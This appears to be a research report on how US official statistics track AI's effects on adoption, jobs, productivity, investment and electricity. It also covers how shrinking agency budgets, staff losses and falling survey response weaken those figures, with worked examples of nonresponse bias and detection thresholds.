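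Surveys outside the government often report much higher AI adoption than official ones. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. Private payment data in FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) show that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, when the BTOS found about 24 percent using any AI. An economist at the Federal Reserve (2026) compared three adoption surveys to explain such gaps. Who answers, what counts as AI and whether large firms are weighted more heavily can each change the result substantially. For tracking growth, these choices matter less than keeping the question and the kind of sample the same.

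### Do employers know what AI does to their workforce?

The Census Bureau has twice used the BTOS to ask employers whether AI has changed their total employment. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026), 2.8 percent of firms said in the winter of 2023–24 that AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, 2.6 percent said it had reduced it, and the rest reported no change. Two years later, 2.3 percent reported an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease. Yotzov and colleagues got a similar answer from executives. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years, although the executives expected AI to cut jobs at their firms by 0.7 percent over the next three.

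These answers are good evidence that few firms have knowingly replaced many workers with AI. They are weaker evidence about the total effect on jobs, because an employer sees only part of it. The Congressional Research Service gives an example from trade. Between 2004 and 2011, BLS asked employers why they had made mass layoffs, and they attributed about 11,000 job losses a year to moving work abroad. Later studies, which compared industries with more and less competition from Chinese imports, estimated the loss of manufacturing jobs at about 76,000 a year. A furniture maker that lost its customers to a foreign rival had not moved any work abroad, so it would have given another reason, such as low sales. Today, a firm that loses business to a competitor using AI could also give low sales as the reason for its layoffs.

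Employers also have reasons to give misleading answers. A company with slow sales may blame layoffs on AI to look innovative, while one worried about its staff's reaction or a tax on AI may play down the effect. A yes-or-no question also becomes hard to answer once a firm has used AI for years. If a firm bought AI software, reorganised a department and then hired fewer people, its managers may not know which change was responsible.

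### Exposure scores and the household survey

Because of these limits, many economists look at what has happened to workers instead. The CPS records people's occupations and whether they have a job, but has no question on AI. Researchers therefore need another source to identify which occupations AI is likely to affect.

Most of them start from O*NET, a database sponsored by the Department of Labor that describes more than 900 occupations, including the tasks that make up each one. They turn it into an exposure score, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), an influential example, Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock had people and a language model rate each task. A task counted as directly exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality. If that would need extra software built around the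 model, the task counted for half in their middle measure:

exposure = (directly exposed tasks + ½ × tasks exposed with extra software) ÷ all tasks

"GPTs are GPTs" counts a task as half exposed if the language model needs extra software to help with it. An occupation with 20 equally important tasks, of which 6 are directly exposed and 8 need extra software, therefore scores (6 + 4) ÷ 20 = 0.5. The paper estimated that about 80 percent of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed. The score describes what the technology could do, not whether any employer uses it or whether a worker who finishes in half the time will lose the job or get more work.

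The tasks come from a fairly thin survey. Beech reports that each occupation's profile rests on an average of only 71 observations and that the Department of Labor updates the profiles infrequently, with some data going back to 2006. If AI has already changed what paralegals do, a score based on an old list of their tasks won't fully match their current work.

Researchers turn scores for occupations into figures for industries, cities or the whole country by using counts of how many people do each job in each industry and place. These counts come from another BLS survey, the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics. Economists at Goldman Sachs used it in 2023 to estimate that AI could automate a quarter of work tasks. The survey is more detailed than the CPS but slow to show change, because each annual estimate combines three years of answers. If an occupation shrank from 100,000 jobs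 to 70,000 in one year, a simple three-year average would at first fall only to 90,000. The survey also uses a list of occupations that the government last revised in 2018 and plans to replace in 2028, so new AI-related jobs are counted in older categories until then.

The Current Population Survey (CPS) comes out every month, so researchers usually use it to study recent changes. In 2025, three studies used it to look for effects of AI on jobs, and they reached two different answers.

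Gimbel, Kinder, Kendall and Lee, in work for the Budget Lab at Yale, asked whether people were moving between occupations unusually fast. They used a dissimilarity index, which adds up how much each occupation's share of workers has changed and divides by two. If three occupations have 50, 30 and 20 percent of workers and later have 45, 30 and 25 percent, the index is (5 + 0 + 5) ÷ 2 = 5, so 5 percent of workers would have to switch occupations to restore the original mix. They found no sign of a large disruption. The mix had changed slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than in the early years of the internet, but the faster change had begun before the release.

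Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group compared workers in more and less exposed occupations and found little evidence that the exposed ones were doing worse. Dominski and Lee made a similar comparison but found that greater exposure went with lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The dissimilarity index can only detect changes in the mix of occupations. If AI led employers to cut every occupation by the same proportion, the index would stay at zero. It would also miss an unemployed programmer if enough other programmers had found jobs to keep the occupation's share steady.

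The exposure scores also differ. Eckhardt and Goldschlag group occupations by how exposed they are. Dominski and Lee had chatbots rate tasks against successive stages of AI, from older machine learning to agents, and looked at whether jobs did worse where the score had risen most. An accountant can be among the most exposed workers on one measure and in the middle on another.

The choice of dates may matter most. Dominski and Lee compared the six months from October 2022 with the six months from October 2024. In the first period, technology companies and other office employers were coming off a hiring boom, and interest rates were still rising. Jobs exposed to AI are mostly office jobs, so a cooling market for office workers would produce the same pattern even if no one used AI. Remote work causes a similar problem, because jobs that people can do from home are often ones that AI can help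 with. Goldschlag cites Lambert and Schindler (2026), who suggest that remote work explains some of the changes in employment.

The CPS sample is also large enough for a national unemployment rate, but Goldschlag considers it too small for a group as narrow as programmers aged 22 to 25 (a later section calculates the smallest effect the survey can detect). The survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job has no occupation and therefore no exposure score. If AI mainly reduces hiring for first jobs, some of the people it hurts won't be in either exposure group.

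Together, the first two studies make it unlikely that AI had displaced workers on a large scale by 2025. Dominski and Lee's result is a correlation between two half-years, which could equally reflect AI or the end of a hiring boom. All three studies predate the much more capable models of 2026, so they don't measure those models' effects on jobs.

Better evidence would come from comparing how workers fared at firms that adopted AI and at similar firms that did not. The Census Bureau has both the survey answers on AI use and the records that link workers to employers, but Beech points out that it has not joined the two. The Congressional Research Service says they could be linked.

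### Productivity in the national accounts

If AI lets firms produce more with the same workers and equipment, total factor productivity should rise. Economists calculate its growth as what remains after they subtract the contributions of all the inputs:

productivity growth = output growth − contributions from labour, capital, and purchased materials and services

Since it is a remainder, it also absorbs whatever the statisticians have mismeasured.

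Highfill and Samuels, economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), looked for AI in accounts that BEA and BLS produce together for 61 private industries. The accounts have no entry for AI, so they used the Annual Business Survey to find the quarter of sectors where the most firms used it, such as information and professional services. They then compared how productivity growth changed after 2021 in the high-use industries and in the rest:

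| Average productivity growth, % a year | 1998–2021 | 2022–2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High AI use | 0.75 | 2.01 | +1.26 |
| Other industries | 0.47 | −0.41 | −0.88 |

The paper's main estimate is the difference between the two changes, about 2.1 percentage points a year, which is statistically significant. That is a very large difference, and there are good reasons to doubt that AI explains it. About two-fifths of it comes from the other industries doing worse, which may have more to do with the aftermath of the pandemic than with AI. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so nearly half of the "after" period came before it. A sector counted as high-use if at least about 7 percent of its firms used AI, and it's hard to see how so few firms could have had such a large effect.

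When Highfill and Samuels chose the high-use sectors from 2018 data instead of 2022 data, the estimate fell to 0.9 points with a standard error of 1.0, so the true value could easily be zero. Both versions suggest that high-use industries relied less on labour. Highfill and Samuels call the results preliminary, and the paper is more useful for showing what the accounts can't yet do than as evidence that AI has raised productivity.

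Brookings explains that national accounts mostly treat company spending on preparing data, writing prompts or reorganising work around AI as a running cost, not an investment. Productivity then looks worse while firms are adapting and better once the changes bring results, a pattern economists call the J-curve. Free chatbots add nothing to measured output, however much time they save, and if a software company adds AI features at the same price, the price index may not register the improvement. Similar problems arose with computers, which the economist Robert Solow said in 1987 were showing up everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Economists took about 13 years to agree on how much computers had added to growth, and during that time statistical agencies changed how they counted software and measured computer prices.

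BEA has also been working to measure the size of the AI industry. Its director, Vipin Arora, promised in a June 2026 blog post (Arora (2026)) to release experimental statistics within the year on how much AI production, including building data centres and developing algorithms, adds to the economy.

### Investment, chips and electricity

Official figures on AI investment are spread across categories that weren't designed to measure it. The Census Bureau publishes monthly spending on data-centre construction, but the servers inside count as computer equipment, along with servers for other uses. The 2025 edition of its Annual Integrated Economic Survey should help, since it is due to ask firms how much they spend on AI, but it isn't out yet. The release that Newsroom America carried on 24 November 2026 covers 2024. The bureau also proposed dropping its question about software spending from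 2025 onwards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* opposed this on the grounds that much AI spending is on software.

Import statistics have a similar problem. The bureau compiles them from customs forms, on which importers give each product a code. No code covers AI chips alone. A graphics processor may arrive as an integrated circuit, as a computer part or inside a finished server, and a server assembled in Mexico counts as an import from Mexico even if a Taiwanese factory made its most valuable chips. Customs data can show a surge in server imports and reliably record their value, but analysts have to rely on company reports and estimates for the number of AI chips.

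The Energy Information Administration collects monthly electricity sales from utilities and divides them among homes, businesses, industry and transport. Most data centres are counted under businesses, together with offices, shops and hospitals, so the figures don't show them separately. Analysts can still learn something from where sales are growing. Between 2019 and 2023, electricity sales to businesses rose by about 14 billion kilowatt-hours in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, while such sales fell in most states. But sales understate the electricity used by data centres that generate their own power with gas turbines.

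The best-known national estimate of data centres' electricity use comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre, rather than a statistical agency. In December 2024 it estimated that data centres had used about 176 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4 percent of US electricity. Its researchers multiplied the number of servers in use by the power each one draws and added an allowance for cooling. They needed the official total for US electricity use only to calculate the percentage. They projected a share of 6.7 to 12 percent for 2028, and a regular official count of data-centre power use would help to narrow that range.

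### Forecasts that official figures will settle

Forecasts of AI's economic effects often depend on official statistics, first as inputs and later to check the results. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu started from Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores and official wage data. He estimated that within ten years firms would find AI worth using for tasks making up 4.6 percent of the economy, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by 14.4 percent on average. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over the decade. Goldman Sachs economists expected AI to add about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker once firms had widely adopted it. We could only tell which forecast was closer from the official productivity figures.

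Some forecasters name in advance the official series that will test their forecasts. In 2021 Erik Brynjolfsson, who expected AI to speed up growth, and Robert Gordon, who did not, bet $400 on whether US productivity growth in private business outside farming would average more than 1.8 percent a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. BLS publishes the figure that will decide the bet.

That figure is output per hour worked, so revisions to the jobs count affect it. The benchmark revision for March 2025 cut the jobs count by about 0.6 percent, which meant the same output had come from fewer workers. All else equal, that correction added about 0.6 percentage points to measured productivity growth for the year. The increase had nothing to do with AI, yet it is nearly as large as the gain Acemoglu expects from AI over ten years.

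Other predictions concern outcomes that the agencies only partly measure. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push US unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. The CPS will show whether unemployment reached 10 percent. No official series counts entry-level white-collar jobs, so people could still disagree after five years about whether AI had eliminated half of them.

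## How far have the agencies' budgets, staff and survey response fallen?

The budgets of the US agencies whose figures will settle these forecasts have slowly lost purchasing power since about 2010, and response to their surveys has slowly fallen for at least a decade. Between autumn 2024 and mid-2026, the agencies lost staff much faster than in the years before.

The fullest record comes from the American Statistical Association, the professional body for US statisticians. The association campaigns for better funding of the agencies, so it is not a neutral source. But its *2026 Midyear Update* (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026) takes most of its numbers from government budget documents and personnel records, which anyone can check.

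### Seventeen years of shrinking budgets

Pierson and colleagues found that nine agencies with comparable records lost an average of 19 percent of their purchasing power between fiscal 2009 and fiscal 2026. The figure excludes the big censuses, whose costs jump every few years. The US government's fiscal 2026 ran from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026.

The BLS budget lost 20.5 percent of its purchasing power between 2009 and 2026. Congress gave BLS $597.2 million in 2009 and $708.5 million in 2026, an increase of about 19 percent, but prices across the economy rose by about 49 percent in that time. The 2026 budget was therefore worth $474.6 million in 2009 dollars. Most of the loss had happened by 2022, when the budget was already 17 percent below its 2009 level after inflation.

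The starting year affects these results. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, for example, had just received a large budget increase in 2009, which makes its later fall of 27 percent look worse. Adjusting for inflation with a general price index probably understates what the survey agencies have lost. Interviewing households now takes more labour, travel and attempts at contact, according to the Census Bureau in Newsroom America's *Census Bureau to Host Webinar on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026).

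The administration has asked for much deeper cuts than Congress has made. For fiscal 2026 it proposed cutting the BLS budget from $704.0 million to $648.0 million, but Congress raised it to $708.5 million, according to the *FY 2026 Final LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by the Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA), which lobbies for research funding. The administration also proposed ending all funding for the statistics programme of the National Center for Education Statistics, but Congress kept that funding at the previous year's level. Congress did accept cuts of about 6 percent at the Bureau of Justice Statistics and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA).

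An agency may not get to use all the money Congress approves. For fiscal 2025, Congress gave the education centre about $122 million for statistics. The Department of Education and the White House budget office agreed to spend only $41 million of it, a decision Pierson and colleagues believe is unprecedented. The department had until September 2026 to spend the rest.

The fiscal 2027 request follows the same pattern. The table combines budget changes from Pierson and colleagues with dollar figures from the American Statistical Association's *FY27 Statistical Agency Budget Developments* (2026).

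| Agency or account | Change after inflation, 2009–2026 | 2026 budget, $ million | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLS | −20.5% | 708.5 | 668.0 | 716.5 |
| BEA | −15.0% | 110.3 | 114.0 | 114.2 |
| Census Bureau, regular surveys | −8.7% | 318.5 | 288.5 | 288.5 |
| Energy Information Administration | −18.5% | 135.0 | 135.4 | 135.0 |
| Education statistics | −17.4% | 121.5 | 42.2 | 61.0 |
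| Health statistics | −18.7% | 187.4 | 175.3 | 187.4 |

The House rejected the cut to BLS and would raise its budget by 1.1 percent. That is less than the 2.5 percent inflation that Pierson and colleagues assume for the year, so BLS would still lose a little in real terms. The House would halve the budget for education statistics. It would keep the Census Bureau's total flat but move about $30 million from the regular surveys to the 2030 census and other periodic programmes. The Constitution requires the census, and its costs rise late in each decade, so the regular surveys are likely to keep facing this pressure until 2030.

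The Senate's draft bills, all released by 17 November 2026, are more generous. They would hold funding for science and statistical agencies flat or raise it modestly, according to COSSA's *Senate Appropriations Bills Reject Administration’s Proposed Cuts to Science Funding* (2026). By that date Congress had not enacted any of the 12 spending bills for fiscal 2027, and a stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December. COSSA expects several of the bills, and perhaps all, to be delayed until 2027, when the new Democratic majority could rewrite them.

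### The staff losses of 2025 and 2026

Employment at BLS barely changed between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2024, falling by 9 people to 2,321. By 1 July 2026 it had fallen by another 475. The other agencies for which Pierson and colleagues found figures also shrank:

| Agency | Fiscal 2024 | Mid-2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLS | 2,321 | 1,846 | −20% |
| Census Bureau | 13,232 | 10,683 | −19% |
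| BEA | 473 | 374 | −21% |
| Health statistics | 451 | 368 | −18% |
| Energy Information Administration | 371 | 246 | −34% |
| Agricultural statistics | 800 | 484 | −40% |
| Education statistics | about 100 | 12 | −88% |

The figure for the Energy Information Administration is less certain than most of the others. It comes from budget documents, which give the full-time posts an agency plans to pay for, while the figures for BLS and the Census Bureau count people on the payroll. BEA's loss was 10 percent in the budget documents and 21 percent on the payroll.

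BLS lost staff even though it had slightly more dollars in fiscal 2026 than the year before. The administration dismissed recent hires still on probation, ordered staff back to the office, laid people off at some agencies and offered others months of pay to resign. At the education centre, it dismissed all but three of about 100 employees in March 2025. A hiring freeze then made it hard to replace people who left.

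Staff losses continued into 2026. Many people who took the offers stayed on the payroll until late 2025. Johnson, using the same government personnel site, put the BLS loss at 13 percent by January 2026 and 20 percent by July.

Seven agencies, including BLS and the Census Bureau, were hiring again by the summer of 2026, but the early effect was small. The Census Bureau gained 82 employees in June, after losing more than 2,500 in under two years. The agricultural statistics service advertised dozens of jobs in St. Louis, but it is moving positions there from Washington, and its parent department expects many of the affected staff to leave rather than move.

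New employees will need time to learn what the departed staff knew. *The Nation's Data at Risk* (Bowen, Citro and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agencies lost both senior managers who trained newer staff and recent hires with up-to-date technical skills. The monthly jobs figure depends on many small rules, such as removing poll workers from the November count in election years, and staff have to know why each rule exists and notice when it stops working.

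Many senior jobs are also empty or filled temporarily. On 1 July 2026, only six of the 13 agencies had a permanent head, and 12 of the 36 leadership posts at BLS were empty. The Census Bureau had not had a permanent director since early 2025, and temporary appointees ran 18 of its 43 divisions and offices. The president dismissed the last permanent BLS commissioner in August 2025, and a Senate committee approved his nominee for the job in July 2026.

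### Fewer people answer the surveys

In 2013, 90 percent of households in the Current Population Survey (CPS) sample responded, according to the investment firm NISA. The response rate fell to 67 percent by July 2025 and to 64 percent in November 2025, the lowest on record and one point below the previous low, during the pandemic. With a sample of about 60,000 households, the number of responses fell from around 54,000 a month in 2013 to around 38,000.

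Most of this decline happened before the staff cuts, at about two percentage points a year. The 64 percent figure for November 2025 may slightly overstate the lasting decline, because the survey was restarting that month after the government shutdown.

The response rate for the Current Employment Statistics (CES) survey of employers looks much worse, at around 40 percent. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics points out that the two rates are not directly comparable, because each survey has its own eligibility rules.

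Employers are also answering later. The Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* reports that the share of participating employers who answer in time for the first estimate of each month's employment has been falling since 2015. The share who answer in time for the second and third estimates has fallen less, so the first estimate, which gets the most attention, uses a shrinking share of the answers that eventually arrive.

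Observers disagree about how bad the problem is for business surveys. NISA argues that the crisis is mostly limited to household surveys. Johnson reports that David Wilcox, a former research director at the Federal Reserve, describes business surveys as being on life support. The late answers partly support NISA's view, since they still count towards the third estimate. But a response rate of only two in five sampled employers is poor, and the rate for the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the main official source on AI adoption, is far lower.

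Survey response was falling well before 2025, so US politics since then can't be the main reason fewer Americans answer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics said in 2023 that response to most federal surveys had been falling for many years, and that the pandemic sped this up because the people who used to fill in its business surveys were working from home. Several European countries also saw response to their employment surveys fall for years before the pandemic. Response to Britain's labour force survey fell below 20 percent, and the country's statistical office stopped publishing the standard figures for a time.

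Politics and distrust could still make things worse. Only 38 percent of farmers answered the agricultural statistics service's March 2026 survey of planting plans, down from 44 percent a year earlier and the lowest rate on record. An official at the service blamed growing distrust among farmers, some of whom had just seen it make a large revision to its corn acreage figures. The service planned to survey about 35 percent more farmers for its June acreage report.

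Surveys also show some loss of public trust in federal statistics. Bowen and colleagues found that the share of US adults who tend to trust them fell from 57 percent in June 2025 to 52 percent in September. The change is fairly small and covers a short period, but it's a bad sign for voluntary surveys.

### What the agencies have stopped producing

With less money and fewer people, the agencies have dropped or reduced a number of products:

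| Agency | What it ended or reduced |
|---|---|
| BLS | Monthly state figures on job openings and turnover, which become annual; some specialised producer price indexes; price collection in Lincoln, Provo and Buffalo |
| BEA | Accounts for tourism, the arts, the marine economy, small business and the digital economy; GDP for US territories |
| Energy Information Administration | Several reports, including some figures on natural gas production |
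| Education statistics | 25 of 74 studies and data tools inactive, 9 more reduced |
| Census Bureau | The 2026 field test for the next census, from five sites to two |

BEA blamed its budget for ending the digital economy account, which measured activity such as software and cloud computing. The account was BEA's closest equivalent to the AI production statistics its director has promised. BLS cut price collection in some cities in 2025, saying it no longer had the resources to collect everything. It also suspended part of its price sample in other cities, so the national inflation figure now depends more on estimated prices.

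The loss of monthly state figures on job openings makes it harder to study how AI affects hiring. If firms in one state adopted AI tools quickly in the spring and firms in a neighbouring state didn't, monthly figures could show whether job openings started to diverge in the summer. An annual figure would combine the months before and after the change.

Tight budgets also make it harder for agencies to share data and work. Johnson notes that BEA has lacked the money to obtain the Internal Revenue Service tax tabulations it uses to estimate personal income. The CPS needs money from two departments, because BLS pays for much of the Census Bureau's work on it. In early 2026 Congress had funded the Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, but not yet the Labor Department, which includes BLS.

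The headline figures have held up much better. BLS was back on its normal release schedule by January 2026, about two months after the shutdown, and published the November jobs report on 4 December. Pierson and colleagues found that most agencies, though not the education centre, were still publishing their products regularly. The agencies have protected their headline figures and saved money by cutting detail. The loss of detail is less of a problem for forecasting systems that use national totals than for researchers trying to find AI's effects in particular states, industries or occupations.

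Users of the data seem to see the same difference. In a survey by the research firm SSRS in early 2026, 93 percent of more than 500 users of federal data said that changes in the statistical programmes had affected their work, and 54 percent called the effects major. People with complaints may have been more likely to respond, so those shares are probably too high for users in general. Users told the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, that the jobs report generally met their needs, according to a summary by Legis1, although the office also warned that falling survey response put the report's quality at risk.

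Some agencies have added products. BEA has published experimental nowcasts of how personal income is distributed. The Energy Information Administration has lost about a third of its posts but plans to run its survey of energy use in manufacturing every year instead of every four years. By July 2026 it was on course to finish 25 pilot studies by the end of September, including surveys of data centres in ten states. If the data centre surveys become permanent, they could provide regular official figures on the centres' electricity use.

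## What does falling survey response do to an estimate and to a forecast?

When fewer people answer a survey, the estimate gets noisier and nonresponse bias can grow. An agency can reduce the noise by sending the survey to more people, but that does not remove the bias.

If *r* is the response rate, the bias in a published average is

bias = (1 − r) × (average among those who answer − average among those who don't)

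Suppose unemployment is 4 percent among people who answer a survey and 5 percent among those who don't. The survey's estimate is 4 percent at any response rate, but the error grows as fewer people answer. At a response rate of 90 percent, which the Current Population Survey (CPS) had in 2013, the true unemployment rate would be 4.1 percent and the estimate would be 0.1 points too low. At 64 percent, the CPS response rate in November 2025, the true rate would be 4.36 percent and the estimate would be 0.36 points too low, or about 600,000 unemployed people in the United States.

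The one-point gap is an assumption, since the Census Bureau has no answers from the people who didn't respond. The bureau weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on characteristics such as age, sex and race. The weights correct for young men answering less often than older women, but not for unemployed young men answering less often than employed young men.

The noise is easier to calculate. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so a fall in response from 90 to 64 percent raises it by 19 percent (√(0.90 ÷ 0.64) ≈ 1.19). To undo that, the bureau would have to contact about 41 percent more households.

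Response to some employer surveys has fallen further. The job openings and wage cost figures below come from *The Daily Dish*, a newsletter from the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank. The last two columns assume that the sample stays the same size.

| Survey | Response rate | Share of the gap that becomes bias | Rise in standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPS, 2013 to November 2025 | 90% to 64% | 10% to 36% | 19% |
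| Job openings, 2014 to 2024 | 68% to 33% | 32% to 67% | 43% |
| Employers' wage costs, 2014 to 2024 | 73% to 46% | 27% to 54% | 26% |

The Census Bureau's longer AI questionnaire had a 10 percent response rate, so an estimate from it is off by about 90 percent of any difference between firms that answered and firms that didn't.

### How small an AI effect could the household survey detect?

Suppose AI is making it harder for young people to find work in exposed occupations such as programming. An economist has CPS answers from 1,000 young workers in these occupations, 6 percent of them unemployed, and wants to compare them with a later sample of the same size. If both were simple random samples, the smallest change that would count as statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level is

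1.96 × √(2 × 0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 1,000) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

With 1,000 answers, the economist would have to report no significant change if unemployment rose from 6 to 8 percent, even though a third more people would be out of work. If the response rate fell from 90 to 64 percent, the survey would get 711 answers instead of 1,000, and the threshold for a significant change would rise to about 2.5 percentage points.

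If the true rise were exactly 2.1 points, the measured rise would still fall below the threshold about half the time by chance. The true rise would have to be about 3.0 points with 1,000 answers, or 3.5 points with 711, for the economist to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

CPS interviewers visit an address for four months in a row, leave it alone for eight months, then return for four more. Three-quarters of the addresses are therefore the same from one month to the next, and half are the same as a year earlier. People who had a job last month usually still have one, so this overlap makes changes easier to detect. But the bureau picks addresses in clusters to save on travel and weights the answers unequally, and both make the estimates noisier than those from a simple random sample of the same size. The overlap helps less with young workers, who move often, because the survey follows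 addresses rather than people.

Economists can combine several months of data to get a larger sample. But many of the same people answer each month, so twelve months of data contain much less information than twelve separate samples would. Combining months also blurs the date when a change began. The 2025 studies that found little sign of AI in employment data would therefore probably have missed an effect of one or two points on a narrow group.

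### Do low response rates make the figures worse?

Nonresponse bias is the share of people who don't respond multiplied by the average gap between respondents and nonrespondents, so a low response rate adds no bias if the two groups are alike. A survey with 90 percent response and a gap of 5 points has a bias of 0.5 points, while one with 50 percent response and a gap of half a point has a bias of 0.25 points. The response rate alone is therefore a poor guide to bias, and the way to determine the bias is to compare the survey's estimates with a more complete source.

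**Monthly job revisions.** The San Francisco Fed's *Do Low Survey Response Rates Threaten Data Dependence?* (2025) offers the most reassuring evidence. It measured how much BLS revised each month's job growth between its first and second estimates. The average revision since 2022 was about the same as in 1990–2019, even though response to the employer survey had fallen from around 60 percent before the pandemic to under 45 percent. The paper found a similar pattern for consumer prices. BLS made unusually large revisions in August 2025, but the San Francisco Fed's *Update on Payroll Employment Gains Data Revisions* found them similar to other large revisions over the past 60 years.

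Ryan Decker, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, reached a less comfortable result. Decker (2026), in *Measuring Payroll Employment*, followed the private jobs level from the first estimate to the third and left out the two extreme months at the start of the pandemic:

| Period | Average revision, % of private employment |
|---|---|
| 2007–2009 | 0.065 |
| 2010–2014 | 0.041 |
| 2015–2019 | 0.028 |
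| 2020–2025 | 0.065 |
| January to August 2025 | 0.059 |

With private employment of about 135 million, the rise from 0.028 to 0.065 percent is a rise from about 38,000 to 88,000 jobs. The results differ mainly because they compare the present with different periods. The San Francisco Fed's average goes back to 1990 and includes the large revisions of that year and of the 2007–2009 recession, while the period with the smallest revisions in Decker's analysis is the five years just before the pandemic. BLS also aims to survey about twice as many worksites as it did in 2002, which should have made revisions smaller, so a return to the old average is less reassuring than it seems.

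Missing answers explain only part of the increase. Decker found that new seasonal factors accounted for about two-thirds of the revisions in 2021–2024. In 2025 they accounted for less than a tenth, so late answers caused most of that year's revisions. Many of the late answers came from public bodies. The Congressional Research Service reports that government employment made up nearly half of the large revisions to May and June 2025. BLS researchers found no consistent pattern among the private employers that report late.

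Late answers do only temporary harm, because BLS includes them in the next estimate. In *BLS revisions to payroll data are concerning*, Horrigan says that about 60 percent of the firms that have agreed to take part answer in time for the first estimate, down from about 70 percent before the pandemic, and about 95 percent answer by the third. The response rate of around 40 percent is a share of all the firms BLS tried to recruit. Monthly revisions can't reveal an error caused by firms that never answer, because those firms' answers are missing from all three estimates.

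Errors from firms that never answer the survey show up in the benchmark revision, the yearly check against tax records. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026), the survey had overestimated March 2025 employment by 862,000 jobs, or 0.5 percent, before seasonal adjustment. The 898,000 given earlier is the seasonally adjusted figure. The average revision over the previous ten years was 0.2 percent.

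Decker split these misses into error from the model for new and closed firms and error from everything else. In the years with large misses around the 2008 recession, the model accounted for 82 percent of the error on average. It accounted for 34 percent in 2022, 2024 and 2025, and for 14 percent in 2025 alone. Most of the recent error therefore came from the survey.

That makes nonresponse a possible cause, but the remainder also contains differences between what a firm tells the survey and what it reports on its tax forms, and Decker can't separate the two. The 2025 share is also low partly because BLS had already adjusted the model, removing more than 200,000 jobs of error.

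The next year's error was small, although response had not recovered. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) puts the error for March 2026 at 79,000 jobs, or 0.1 percent. Low response therefore does not always produce large errors. Decker has concerns about the survey but still considers it highly accurate, and no revision in the past 20 years has reached 1 percent of private employment.

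The small total error hides larger errors in single industries. BLS had overestimated retail employment by about 155,000 jobs and underestimated transport and warehousing by about 135,000, errors that nearly cancelled out. In the information industry, which includes software publishers, film studios and telephone companies, the monthly figures were 87,000 jobs too low, or 3 percent. An economist looking there for job losses from AI in the summer of 2026 would have found losses that the tax records don't confirm.

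Economists can't run this check on the unemployment rate. No register lists everyone who is looking for work, so there is no near-complete count to correct the CPS against. BLS hardly revises the unemployment rate, so it seems more stable than the jobs figure, but Decker points out that this is no evidence that it is more accurate.

Housing is the largest part of the consumer price index, and Loewenstein, Montag and Verbrugge (2026) report in *Nonresponse Imputations and Related Measurement Issues in the CPI for Shelter* that about 40 percent of the observations in the index's rent survey are now missing. BLS fills each gap with the average rent change for homes in the same rent tier. But Loewenstein and colleagues found that nonresponse is also related to other characteristics, such as building type and how long the tenant has lived there, which are related to how fast rents rise.

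The bias formula predicts a problem here. With 60 percent response and a one-point difference in annual rent growth between respondents and nonrespondents, measured rent growth would be wrong by 0.4 points. Loewenstein and colleagues tried several other ways of filling in the missing data from the characteristics BLS records about a home. The resulting indexes were similar, so they conclude that any bias may be modest. This is the best direct evidence that low response can be fairly harmless, but all of these methods depend on the recorded characteristics. If tenants stop answering because of a steep rent increase, no method based on building type would fully correct the bias.

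For other goods and services, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects roughly 100,000 prices a month. When a price is missing, staff prefer to estimate it from prices they did collect for the same item in the same area, which *Imputation* (BLS, 2025) calls home cell imputation. If a shoe shop in Denver gives no price, BLS assumes its prices changed like those of other Denver shoe shops. If too few of those shops gave prices, BLS uses different-cell imputation, which applies the price change from outside the cell, such as from shoe shops in other cities.

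Different-cell imputation accounted for 9 percent of the filled-in prices in February 2025, 32 percent in July and 36 percent in August, then the highest since the data began in 2019, according to Bloomberg Law's *BLS Leans More on Second-Best Option for Filling in CPI Blanks* (2025). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Imputation source for the commodities and services price survey, percent* (2026) shows it between 34 and 40 percent in every month from November 2025 to October 2026, when it was 38 percent. In October 2025, when the shutdown stopped collection, BLS carried earlier prices forward instead. These are shares of the filled-in prices, not of all prices.

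The jump came as BLS cut its price collection, and it happened within six months, too quickly to be the result of a gradual decline in shops' willingness to respond. BLS dropped three cities and suspended an average of about 15 percent of the sample in the other 72 areas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Price Index* (2025). When BLS simulated past inflation without the three cities, the 12-month rate differed by less than 0.01 percentage points on average. This suggests that dropping the cities had little effect on the national figure, but the simulation did not cover the 15 percent cut elsewhere, and BLS had not measured the effect on local figures or single items.

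Borrowed prices should distort local figures the most. If Denver shoe prices rise by 5 percent while prices elsewhere rise by 1 percent, a borrowed figure records 1 percent for Denver. A forecasting model trained on such data would overestimate how closely cities' prices move together. The San Francisco Fed's test of price revisions can't detect these errors, because BLS normally revises the price index only to update its seasonal factors.

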